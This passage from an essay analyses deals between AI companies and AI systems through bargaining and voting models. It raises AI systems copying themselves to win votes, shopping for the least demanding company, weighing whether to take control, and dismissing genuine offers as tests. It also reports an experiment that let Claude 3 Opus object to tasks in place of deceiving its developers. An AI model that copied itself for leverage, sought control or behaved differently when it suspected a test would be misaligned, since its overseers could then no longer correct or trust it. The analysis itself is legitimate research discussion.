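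There is also no settled rule for who has to consent. Under majority rule with one vote per instance, a system could win by copying itself. Under mutual consent, someone has to decide who can consent for people. If each AI company can make its own deal, a system needs only one willing company and can look for the one that demands the least, much as a proposer in the dollar game looks for the voter who will accept the smallest share. That company's terms may still affect everyone else. The voting models give very different results under majority rule and mutual consent, so they can't predict much about a settlement until the parties have fixed this rule.

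No one knows how patient an AI system is, so people can't tell what discount factor to assign to it or which of the models' predictions apply. A system that cares only about its current task may want payment immediately and would place little value on money in escrow. One that cares about the distant future may be willing to wait decades, but it may also have more to gain from taking control.

Human promises may be the weakest part of the analogy, because the default in the voting models takes effect automatically. An AI company can't bind future governments, and its own leaders may change their minds. AI systems have no legal right to own property, so people could empty an account they had set up for one. Developers also control much of what a system sees and regularly test systems in invented situations, so a system might reject a genuine offer because it looks like another test. Transformer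 reports a proposal by Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton for companies to mark real offers with a credible sign of honesty and to compensate systems they have deceived in safety tests.

People have kept at least one such promise on a small scale. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving them. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. When they offered a deal, it accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and they made the donation. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objections to Fish.
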